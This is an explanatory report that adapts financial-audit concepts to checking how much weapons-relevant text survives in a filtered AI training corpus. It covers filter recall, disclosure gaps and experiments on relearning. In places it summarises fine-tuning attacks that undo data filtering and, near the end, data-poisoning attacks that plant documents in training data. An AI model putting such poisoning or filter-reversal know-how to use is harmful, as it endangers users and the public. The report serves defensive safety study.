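# Materiality and audit risk in auditing hazardous text left in AI training data

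## What an audit opinion means and what a training-data filter leaves behind

A large language model is trained on a corpus of text, which for current systems contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A small part of that text deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some developers filter this text out before training, hoping that a model not trained on it will be less able to help someone build a weapon. Filters make mistakes, so some of the text remains in the corpus.

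When a filter leaves some hazardous text in the training data, someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and outsiders need a reason to believe a developer who claims to be below that amount. Financial auditors have long dealt with similar problems. They cannot check every transaction of a large company, yet banks and shareholders rely on their opinion of its accounts. Applying their methods to a training corpus is still only a proposal.

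### What a financial auditor does

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit, in the broadest sense, as an independent examination of an entity that ends in an opinion about it. Modern auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders owned the new industrial companies but professional managers ran them, so the shareholders needed a way to hold the managers to account.

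An audit starts with a claim by management. Suppose a retailer reports that the goods in its warehouses are worth $50 million. The auditor judges this figure against criteria, the written accounting rules for which goods count and how to value them. A misstatement is a difference between what the company reports and what the criteria require. It can come from fraud or honest error, and the auditor has to consider both.

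Auditors do not promise to find every misstatement. An error is material if it is large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. In a $50 million inventory, a $10 million error might lead a bank to refuse a loan, but a $200 pricing error would not affect anyone's decision. Auditors set a materiality threshold in advance and plan their tests around it. They can still give a favourable opinion if smaller errors remain in the accounts.

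An audit opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that no material misstatement remains. Accountants also sell a service that gives limited assurance, which is lower confidence based on less work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, links reasonable assurance to audit risk. Its standard *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The definition does not cover the opposite mistake of condemning sound accounts. *AS 1101* requires the auditor to reduce audit risk to "an appropriately low level" but does not specify a percentage.

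Audit risk has three components. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material error before considering the company's safeguards. Jewellery stock, for example, carries more inherent risk than bricks because it is easier to steal. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will neither prevent nor catch such an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will also miss it. An auditor can only assess the company's inherent and control risks, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better testing. The higher the company's risks, the more evidence the PCAOB expects the auditor to gather.

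Auditors gather that evidence with two kinds of test. A test of controls checks whether the company's safeguards work. For example, the auditor might check whether warehouse staff recount the shelves each month and whether anyone follows up the differences. A substantive test checks the figure itself, for instance by counting the boxes. To assess control risk below its maximum, an auditor must first test the controls, even if the written procedures are good.

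This report uses an invented corpus throughout to show how these terms might carry over to training data. The corpus holds 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, an average of 1,000 tokens per document. Before filtering, 1 million of the documents are hazardous, meaning that they meet the audit's written definition of weapons-relevant text. The developer claims that its filter catches 99.5% of them. If so, 5,000 hazardous documents remain, one in every two million documents in the corpus. At the average length, they hold about 5 million tokens.

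| Audit term | Meaning for a filtered corpus |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The written standard against which the auditor judges the developer's claim |
| Misstatement | A difference between what the developer claims and what the criteria require it to report |
| Materiality threshold | The amount of surviving text above which users of the opinion would decide differently |
| Audit risk | The risk of a favourable opinion on a corpus that holds a material amount of surviving text |
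| Inherent risk | The risk of a material amount of hazardous text before any filter is considered |
| Control risk | The risk that the developer's filter and checks fail to remove or catch that text |
| Detection risk | The risk that the auditor's substantive tests miss a material amount that is there |
| Test of controls | A test of whether the filter and the procedures around it work |
| Substantive test | A test of the filtered corpus itself, whatever the filter is said to do |

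Mökander thinks the analogy between financial audits and AI audits is useful but "only goes so far", because analogies can carry unexamined assumptions from one field into another. One such assumption is that the auditor has a list of the items to be checked. The retailer's auditor can compare the shelves with a stock list, but nobody keeps a list of the hazardous documents in a web-scale corpus. The figure of 1 million is invented for this example. A real auditor would have to estimate it, and the 99.5% claim depends on it.

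### How a filter works, and what it costs to miss less

A developer with billions of documents cannot have experts read them, and running a large language model over all of them is expensive. Developers therefore usually apply a cheap, crude test first and a better one second. The first stage is a keyword list. Any document with too few listed terms stays in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, typically a small language model trained on labelled examples, which scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a cut-off and deletes every document that scores above it.

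O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a pipeline of this kind to remove biology text from the training data of small research models. They used a language model to extract 6,178 terms from 15,231 scientific papers, and sent any document containing at least two of those terms to a second stage. About 92% of a web corpus of roughly 410 million documents needed no second check. The second stage was a classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled documents. Even when they applied both stages to all of the data, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

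Three measures describe how well such a filter works. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are hazardous, and the filter deletes 95 of them along with 95 harmless documents. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents it removes, is 95%. Its miss rate, the share of hazardous documents it leaves in, is 5%, and the two always add up to 100%. Its precision, the share of deleted documents that were hazardous, is 95 out of 190, or 50%. High recall doesn't ensure high precision, since a filter that deleted all 10,000 documents would have 100% recall but only 1% precision.

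A hazardous document that the keyword list misses never reaches the classifier, so the pipeline's recall is the list's recall multiplied by the share of the hazardous documents the list flags that the classifier also catches. To reach 99.5% overall, a keyword list that catches 99.8% needs a classifier that catches about 99.7% of the hazardous documents the list flags. The list that O'Brien and colleagues built had a recall of about 98% on their labelled test documents. In the invented corpus, a list with that recall would miss 20,000 hazardous documents before the classifier ran, four times the total that the developer's claim allows.

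The obvious remedy for misses is to lower the cut-off. It works, at a price. Some hazardous documents look much like ordinary chemistry or biology and get middling or low scores, and many harmless documents get the same scores. A cut-off low enough to take the former takes the latter as well. Here is how that might go in the 10,000-document example, with invented numbers:

| Cut-off | Hazardous removed (of 100) | Harmless removed (of 9,900) | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
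|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Middle | 95 | 95 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Low | 99 | 891 | 99% | 1% | 10% |

Moving the filter from the middle setting to the low one catches four more hazardous documents and deletes 796 more harmless ones. This tradeoff tends to get worse as hazardous text gets rarer. In the 10-billion-document corpus, only one document in 10,000 is hazardous, so a filter that wrongly deletes just 0.1% of the harmless documents deletes about 10 million of them. If it also caught 99.5% of the hazardous documents, only about 9% of the documents it deleted would be hazardous.

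In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the choice of cut-off changed how many documents the filter removed. Their second, smaller dataset was rich in scientific papers and used for the last phase of training. Deleting everything the keyword list flagged removed 9.36% of its documents. Sending the flagged documents to the classifier instead removed 4.96% with a very low cut-off (0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2.02% with a cut-off of 0.5. A developer could call any of these three settings "the filter", so a claim about recall means little unless the developer says which one it used.

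When a filter removes harmless text, the model loses material it could have learned from. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, keyword-only filtering throughout training lowered the average score on general-knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. But *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm in chemistry and biology, the legitimate sciences closest to the target. A developer that sells its model to laboratories therefore has a commercial reason not to lower the filter's cut-off too far, so some hazardous text survives.

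### What developers disclose

The most complete public figures come from *Deep Ignorance*, whose models were made for research. O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published their code, the share of documents removed at each setting, and the keyword list's recall and precision (precision was between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set). They could be open because they filtered for proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but, in the words of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, "is not unsafe in itself". A company that filters for the dangerous material itself has better grounds for keeping its keyword list private, but those grounds do not obviously extend to a recall figure.

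OpenAI released *gpt-oss*, a pair of models that anyone can download, in August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The company's paper on the same models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. These descriptions don't include the filters' recall or precision, or the number of documents removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained about this lack of detail in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and worry about copyright claims.

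Anthropic has published more, though about an experiment. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier for CBRN text and chose a small fine-tuned language model because the most accurate classifier was too expensive to run over a whole corpus. They report that it had an F1 score of 0.94 on test documents written by other models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so an auditor cannot calculate the miss rate from it alone. A filter with 90% recall and 98.4% precision scores 0.94, as does one with 98.4% recall and 90% precision. In the invented corpus, the first would leave 100,000 hazardous documents behind and the second about 16,000. The experiment's main result was that filtering lowered the trained model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. In a later post, Anthropic described filtering as "a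 blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

The documents published with the newest models contain less information on this point. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data processing pipeline, including measures to reduce personal information, but does not mention CBRN filtering. European Union rules also require a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but gives no figures for the filtering. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size range and lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" against illegal content, also without figures or any mention of CBRN text. An omission from a short form is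 weak evidence about what a company does. Either company may filter heavily and measure the result carefully, but an outsider cannot tell whether it does.

Readers of such documents also need to check which filter a developer means. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an input filter that refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. That filter screens what users type into a finished model. It removes nothing from the training corpus, so its success rate can't be used to judge what hazardous text remains there.

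Preliminary searches found no published standard that sets an acceptable level of surviving text, though one may exist. The European summary form doesn't set one either. Developers using it give a general description of the measures they took to remove illegal content, and they don't have to report a number or meet a threshold. The form also covers illegal content, while hazardous text can be legal. *Deep Ignorance* took its examples of what to filter from papers in PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, and such papers are ordinarily lawful to publish and read. A developer could therefore remove every illegal document, fill in the form truthfully, and still have all 1 million hazardous documents in its training data.

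## Stating the claim to be audited

If a developer claimed that its training corpus contains no weapons-relevant text, no auditor could give an opinion on the claim. It doesn't define "weapons-relevant", specify which data belongs to the corpus, or give the date on which it holds. It is also absolute, so confirming it would require reading all 10 billion documents without a single mistake, and one overlooked document would make it false. The developer in the example already knows the claim is false, since by its own figures 5,000 hazardous documents survive.

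Accountants can use *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), to give opinions on subjects other than past financial accounts. Before taking the job, the auditor must check that the subject can be measured consistently and that suitable criteria exist. If either condition fails and the client won't change the terms, the auditor must refuse the job unless the law requires it. The developer also needs its own reasonable basis for its figure and can't use the auditor's report as a substitute.

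### Defining hazardous text

The IAASB sets five tests for suitable criteria. Here is how a definition of hazardous text could fail each one:

| Test | What it requires | A definition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps users decide | Counts every document that names a pathogen, so news reports and school textbooks swamp the total |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions | Ignores chemical weapons, or every language except English |
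| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | Counts "text that could be dangerous in the wrong hands" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | Counts only documents that score above the filter's own cut-off, which makes recall 100% automatically |
| Understandability | Users can understand the result | Gives a score from a private classifier without explaining it |

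A developer could also introduce bias more subtly, by studying what its filter misses and then writing a definition that excludes those documents. The IAASB asks auditors to consider who selected the criteria, and it has more confidence in an engagement if the intended users helped select them. For a training corpus, the users might be a regulator or a company deciding whether to deploy the model.

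Auditors can normally presume that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process and they meet the users' needs. United States policy on "dual use research of concern" is a possible starting point for the criteria. According to *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, the policy covers life-science research that people could misapply to cause serious harm "with no, or only minor, modification". But it was written to oversee research projects, it leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, and reviewers have to judge what makes a threat "significant".

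Researchers who test AI models have written more detailed scales. *SciHazard* (2026) grades questions put to a model by how strictly international rules control the subject and how malicious the request is. An auditor could use the first criterion but not the second, because a document in a corpus has no requester whose intent could be graded. *BioDisclose* (2026) is closer to what an auditor needs because it grades how much a text discloses. On its four-level scale, a short answer with a few operational details ranks higher than a long one that is full of technical terms but gives only background.

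The example audit uses the second kind of definition. A document is hazardous if it concerns a CBRN weapon and contains detail, beyond general background, that would materially help someone make or use one. The experts would use a longer annex to handle borderline cases.

Publishing that annex could help people who want to cause harm, but the IAASB requires that intended users have access to the criteria. It allows access to be limited to those users, as long as the auditor discloses the restriction in the report. The developer could therefore publish the short definition and show the annex only to a regulator. The public would then have less reason to rely on the opinion, because they couldn't check which text counts as hazardous under the annex.

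### How far labellers agree

Whether a definition passes the reliability test is an empirical matter. Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two experts each label 2 of 100 documents hazardous, with only one document in common. They agree on 98 documents, but chance alone would give about 96, so kappa is only 0.49. When hazardous text is rare, experts can agree on a high percentage of documents and still disagree a lot about which ones are hazardous.

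Experts can agree well when they have a clear rubric. Human labellers using the *BioDisclose* scale reached a kappa of 0.93. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 100 samples of model behaviour and reached about 0.7 on the final verdicts, which leaves more room for dispute.

Practising together also helps experts agree. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of experts scoring material about web attacks started with kappas between 0.22 and 0.41 and reached 0.93 to 0.97 after calibration. A fourth expert who checked the scores agreed less closely, at 0.85 on a related measure for the main dataset and 0.59 for a second one. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the original experts learning each other's habits. The fourth expert's results matter more to an audit because the IAASB's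 test concerns different practitioners applying the same criteria.

Language models are cheaper labellers, but their results are mixed. In *SciHazard*, a committee of models matched expert labels with a kappa of 0.96, weighted to penalise near misses less than large ones. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five models separated requests for cyber weapons from requests for security knowledge with a kappa of 0.88, but they disagreed on 318 of the 2,488 requests that all five labelled. The model judge in *FUSE* ranked items in roughly the same order as the experts but gave scores 18 to 24 points higher. If an auditor applied a cut-off chosen by experts to that model's scores, the count of hazardous items would change under the same definition.

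All of these studies labelled prompts, model outputs or security material rather than the ordinary web pages and papers that fill a training corpus, so an audit of such a corpus would need its own agreement figures.

Disagreement over the definition matters most near its boundary, where *BioDisclose* found its automated labeller's most consequential errors and where a filter is also likely to miss more documents. Suppose a second team of experts reads the definition slightly more broadly and counts another 200,000 borderline documents as hazardous. If the filter caught 90% of these, it missed 20,000. The number of hazardous documents left after filtering then rises from 5,000 to 25,000 and recall falls from 99.5% to 97.9%, even though the corpus and the filter are unchanged.

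A larger sample would not settle such a dispute. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that an auditor looks at a misstatement and fails to recognise it. An auditor who examines every item can still make the second error. In the example, three trained experts independently label each document, and a document counts as hazardous if at least two label it that way. The auditor reports their kappa and the number of split decisions.

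### Choosing what to count

In auditing, the population is everything auditors sample from and want to draw conclusions about, as the UK regulator, the FRC, explains in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. A language model's population includes more than one dataset. Pretraining uses most of the text, mid-training adds a smaller set that is often richer in scientific material, and fine-tuning uses examples of how the model should respond. Any of these stages can include synthetic text, which other models wrote.

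A claim about the pretraining data alone could miss hazardous text added later in training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of mid-training text. In one version they applied different filters to the two stages. They also replaced the documents removed from the mid-training set with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. If the classifier wrongly approved a hazardous document, it could have come back as a replacement. The population should therefore be all the data the model trains on, including replacements.

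The population needs to include synthetic text too, because auditors shouldn't assume it is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping to mislead models trained on them. Training on the rewrites often increased the filtered models' scores on tests of proxy knowledge. The researchers suspected that the rewrites had helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests, so the higher scores don't prove that the models learned anything dangerous.

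Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Filtering left O'Brien and colleagues with less text, so they made slightly more than one pass through it to keep the amount of training constant. In two full passes through the example corpus, a model is trained on each of the 5,000 surviving documents twice, for a total of 10,000 exposures. The claim gives the number of distinct documents and states the number of passes separately.

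The next choice is the unit for measuring hazardous text. A 50,000-token textbook with one hazardous passage of 200 tokens adds 1 to a count of hazardous documents, 50,000 to a count of the tokens in those documents, and 200 to a count of hazardous tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, their models lost less ability in biology than models trained with document filtering. A developer using this method could keep the textbook and remove only the passage, so the auditor has to judge each document as it stands after filtering.

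The example counts documents, which experts can label as a whole, and also reports tokens. It fixes document boundaries before filtering so that a developer can't lower the count by joining several hazardous web pages into one file. Counting distinct facts might be closer to what users care about, because 1,000 pages repeating one fact probably teach less than 1,000 pages with a different fact on each. But it would require compiling a list of hazardous facts, which would itself be dangerous.

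Near-copies can also distort the result. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 hazardous documents, made up of 900 near-copies of one text and 100 documents that are all different. A filter that catches every near-copy and half of the other documents has a recall of 95%. If each distinct text is counted once, the filter caught only 51 of 101, a recall of about 50%. The example claim counts every near-copy because the model is trained on every one, but the developer must also report recall by distinct text. Two documents count as near-copies if they share at least 80% of their wording, a figure chosen only for illustration.

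Finally, the claim needs a date. Developers add data and rerun filters, so a corpus that fits the claim in March may not fit it in June. The developer can identify the version with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and changes if anyone alters them. The definition of hazardous text needs a date too, because experts using next year's definition might count different documents. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how concern about the dangers of research can differ before and after periods of prominent attention.

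### Testing for what is missing

A set of accounts contains several kinds of claim, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists five categories, including existence and completeness. Existence means the items in the accounts are real, and completeness means nothing that belongs in the accounts is missing. An auditor needs different evidence for each.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) uses unpaid bills as an example. An auditor can check the bills on a company's list to find out whether it has overstated what it owes. Checking the list won't reveal bills the company left off, so the auditor has to look for those elsewhere, for instance in suppliers' statements or payments the company made later.

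A developer's list of removed documents has the same limitation. "Everything hazardous was removed" is a completeness claim, because it means no hazardous document is missing from the list. In the example, the filter removed 995,000 hazardous documents, about 9% of everything it deleted. An auditor who sampled 1,000 removed documents would find about 90 hazardous ones, which would confirm the filter's precision. But the sample would look the same if the original corpus had contained 2 million hazardous documents and the filter had missed more than half of them. To test completeness, the auditor has to sample the text the filter left in, or start from an outside source, such as a set of known hazardous documents, and search for them.

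The auditor must also check that the developer has handed over the whole corpus. If the inventory omits a dataset, none of its documents can be selected, however carefully the auditor samples the rest. *AS 1105* requires auditors to test the completeness of information that a company produces, or the controls over it, before relying on it.

### Harmless documents that are hazardous together

Even a perfect count of documents would miss the risk that several papers, each harmless alone, together supply the detail that the definition is meant to catch. Models can learn from scattered pieces. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model from which researchers could elicit basic French, although its largely English training documents contained only occasional snippets of the language. Assembling weapons knowledge may take much more than recalling fragments, so this isn't evidence that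 a model can do it in the same way, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

Auditors can't label every combination of documents, because a corpus of 10 billion documents has about 50 billion billion possible pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Removing every document that might contribute to a dangerous combination would take out a large part of ordinary chemistry and biology. The IAASB allows an opinion on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, though the report may then need to explain that it does not cover the whole. The example claim therefore explicitly excludes combinations and leaves them to tests of the trained model.

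### The example claim

The claim below gives the developer's own figure for surviving text. Whether that figure is low enough depends on the materiality threshold.

> On 1 October 2026, the filtered training corpus identified by the attached hash contained no more than 5,000 hazardous documents. The developer estimates that the corpus held 1 million hazardous documents before filtering and that its filter removed at least 99.5% of them. A document in any language is hazardous if it concerns a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and contains detail, beyond general background, that would materially help someone make or use one. At least two of three trained experts must independently reach that judgement using version 1 of the attached annex, dated 1 October 2026. The corpus comprises all text for pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, including synthetic text and replacement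 documents. Before filtering, it held 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents. The experts judge each document as it stands after filtering, using the document boundaries the developer recorded before filtering. Each copy of a document counts once, however many training passes include it. The developer reports separately the number of tokens in surviving hazardous documents, the filter's recall by distinct text, and the number of training passes. Documents that share at least 80% of their wording count as one distinct text. The claim does not cover hazardous knowledge that a model could assemble from individually harmless documents.

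## Measuring how much surviving text teaches a model

Whether 5,000 surviving documents are too many depends on what a model learns from them. The direct way to find out would be to train models on datasets that differ only in how much weapons-relevant text they contain, then test each model on weapons knowledge. But small models score too poorly on such tests to show a difference, and large ones are expensive to train repeatedly. Researchers have therefore filtered out safer stand-in topics, such as medicine, ordinary biology and Spanish. The text they try to remove is called the target text, whatever its topic.

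### Loss and the exposure curve

Most of these experiments measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that comes next had probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. A high loss on the target topic suggests that the filter worked.

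Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target text. The model had 64 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns. The researchers had produced the Spanish versions by machine translation, so they knew exactly which stories were Spanish and could set the miss rate to any value. With ordinary filtering, the loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a few Spanish stories survived.

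To measure this more precisely, they built an exposure curve. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, recorded each model's loss on new Spanish stories, and plotted loss against the number of Spanish tokens. The researchers could then use the curve to convert any other model's loss on Spanish into the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well.

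They used the curve to test selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering. This method steers what the model learns from target text into a small set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. The resulting model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 150 times fewer. What a model learns from surviving text therefore depends on the training method as well as the amount of text, so an exposure curve for one method can't be used for another.

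Someone setting a materiality threshold would want something close to an exposure curve for hazardous text. The Spanish curve is a poor substitute, because even a 1% miss rate left about 7 million Spanish tokens alongside 466 million English ones, or roughly one token in 66. In the invented corpus, the 5 million tokens in surviving documents are one in two million, about 30,000 times sparser. A language is also an unusual thing to remove, because its common words turn up in every story and a model can learn a lot of it from a few stories, whereas a technical detail might appear in only one document.

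Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern with medicine, using models of up to 521 million parameters. Their best classifier had an error rate of 11% against the reference labels, and they flipped a growing share of its decisions at random. The first small increases in error made filtering much less effective, and further increases made less difference. This supports the idea that protection falls fastest when a filter is nearly perfect, as a filter with the 99.5% recall a developer might claim would be. But they flipped decisions in both directions, so their error rate counts harmless text that was removed as well as medical text that was left in. An auditor therefore can't use it to estimate the effect of a 0.5% miss rate.

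In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of this text, or about 137 million tokens. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, where stray biology was most likely to survive. With either filter, the model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. The strict filter gave almost no extra protection by this measure, but did far more damage to the neighbouring subjects. The biology scattered through those articles seems to have taught the model little compared with articles about biology itself.

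Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. Biology also made up a larger share of their data than hazardous text probably does of a real corpus. They warn that larger models learn more from each example and might gain a dangerous capability from very few documents.

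### What happens in larger models

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the protection from filtering as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that a filtered model predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. For their largest model, deleting whole medical documents gave a slowdown of about 30, while removing individual medical tokens gave more than 7,000. A likely reason is that document filtering left in medical sentences from many documents that were not medical overall.

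Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but a slowdown only compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. Someone worried about misuse cares how much the model knows, and a large filtered model could know more than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also say the trend might reverse, because sufficiently capable models could learn from the few samples that filtering misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

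O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest models in this group of studies, with 6.9 billion parameters, for *Deep Ignorance*. They measured knowledge related to biological threats with questions instead of loss. Their keyword list, used alone, probably let about 2% of the target documents through. Even so, models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without being shown the others.

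Surviving text seems to matter less here than in the Spanish experiment, where a few surviving stories made a clear difference. This is probably partly because the experiments used different measures. Loss changes whenever a model gets slightly better at predicting the next word, even if the improvement is only in vocabulary or style, while a question score changes only when the model starts choosing the right answer. A model could therefore learn quite a lot from surviving text before its score changed.

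Question scores can also be too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The remaining questions measure what a model has stored, which is the right measure for surviving text, but they don't cover everything a user could do with the model. For example, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

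### How much text undoes a filter

Another way to measure a filter's effect is to fine-tune the finished model on the target text and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering. Researchers use this test to imitate an attacker, since anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, but their results differ greatly.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats, over about 10,000 updates, and the models resisted the fine-tuning throughout. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages with medicine filtered out. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, or two or three updates, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues got a result between these two.

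| Target text | Model size (parameters) | Measure | Result of fine-tuning the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | Matched the unfiltered model after 0.10 million tokens |
| Wikipedia biology, weak filter | 254 million | Loss on biology articles | Matched the unfiltered model after 85 million tokens |
| Biology related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Multiple-choice questions | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |

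The assessment of the invented corpus depends heavily on which of these results is used. The surviving documents hold about 5 million tokens, which is 50 times the amount that undid the medical filter but only about a sixtieth of the amount that failed to undo the biology filter.

The difference in measure explains much of the conflict, and the best evidence is in *DETER*. For their three smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi also tested how well each filtered model predicted the correct answers to medical questions when it had caught up on medical papers. The table gives the difference in loss on those answers between the filtered model and an unfiltered one, so zero would mean that the filtered model had caught up.

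| Model size | Extra loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Extra loss after matching the unfiltered model on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

None of the three had made any progress on the questions. The fine-tuning had probably taught them the phrasing, layout and common terms of medical papers, but not much medicine. There was also little gap to close, since the largest filtered model's loss on medical papers before fine-tuning was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. On average, it gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it.

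Measuring loss can't fully explain the difference, though, because Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, and their filtered model needed 85 million tokens to catch up. The difference may come from the unfiltered models' training data. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had already trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, so the filtered model had to catch up with one that was already good at predicting exactly that kind of text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, while the attacker fine-tuned on research papers. A few updates on papers trained the filtered model on a style that was less common in the unfiltered model's training data.

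The attacks differed in strength as well. Glarou and Jaggi tried many learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model, and reported the fastest attack. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for their attack. A better-tuned attack might have been more effective against the biology filter, so their result shows resistance to one kind of attack using a large amount of text.

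The gap might instead come from the subject. Medicine might be easier to relearn than specialised biology, since a filtered model still learns a lot about the body from other text. No experiment here varied only the subject, so this remains possible. But Glarou and Jaggi found both fast recovery and no recovery on the same subject and the same models just by changing the test. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because in their experiments the number of tokens needed fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, while the much larger *Deep Ignorance* models resisted relearning for longer.

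The training stage doesn't explain the conflict either, because all three teams filtered the data before training and attacked the model afterwards. But it limits what the attacks show about surviving text, which a model sees during its original training, mixed in with everything else. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn less from target text in later fine-tuning than from the same text in their original training. If so, the *Deep Ignorance* result can't show that 305 million surviving tokens would have been harmless. In *DETER*, the model saw 100,000 tokens all at once, not scattered among billions of others, so the result can't show that this many surviving tokens would be dangerous.

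Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment is another reason not to judge a model by its corpus alone. They trained some models only on filtered data, and others on the same data with regular extra updates that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. The largest model given these updates needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up on medical papers, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. An auditor who examined only the filtered corpus would have found no difference between the two groups' data.

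### Count, share or content

The developer in the example could describe the same surviving text as 5,000 documents or as 0.00005% of the corpus. As corpora grow, a fixed limit on the number of documents becomes stricter than a fixed limit on their share. If a developer builds a corpus ten times as large, with ten times as many hazardous documents, a filter with 99.5% recall leaves the same share but 50,000 documents. To keep the count at 5,000, the filter would need a recall of 99.95%.

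The main argument for using the count comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model behave in a chosen way. Shilov and colleagues summarise *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) as finding that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly the same as models get larger. Larger models usually train on more text, so that number is a smaller share of their data. Shilov and colleagues conclude that larger models will need increasingly accurate filters to get the same protection.

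Poisoned documents and surviving ones can both be about things that the rest of the corpus hardly mentions, so adding more ordinary text might not dilute their effect. But an attacker writes poisoned documents to teach one behaviour, and every copy can repeat the same lesson. The surviving documents, which nobody wrote to train a model, cover different weapons in different amounts of detail, and perhaps only a handful deal with any one fact. Building a weapon also takes many pieces of knowledge and the ability to put them together, so a constant number of documents might be enough to plant a behaviour but not to teach a subject.

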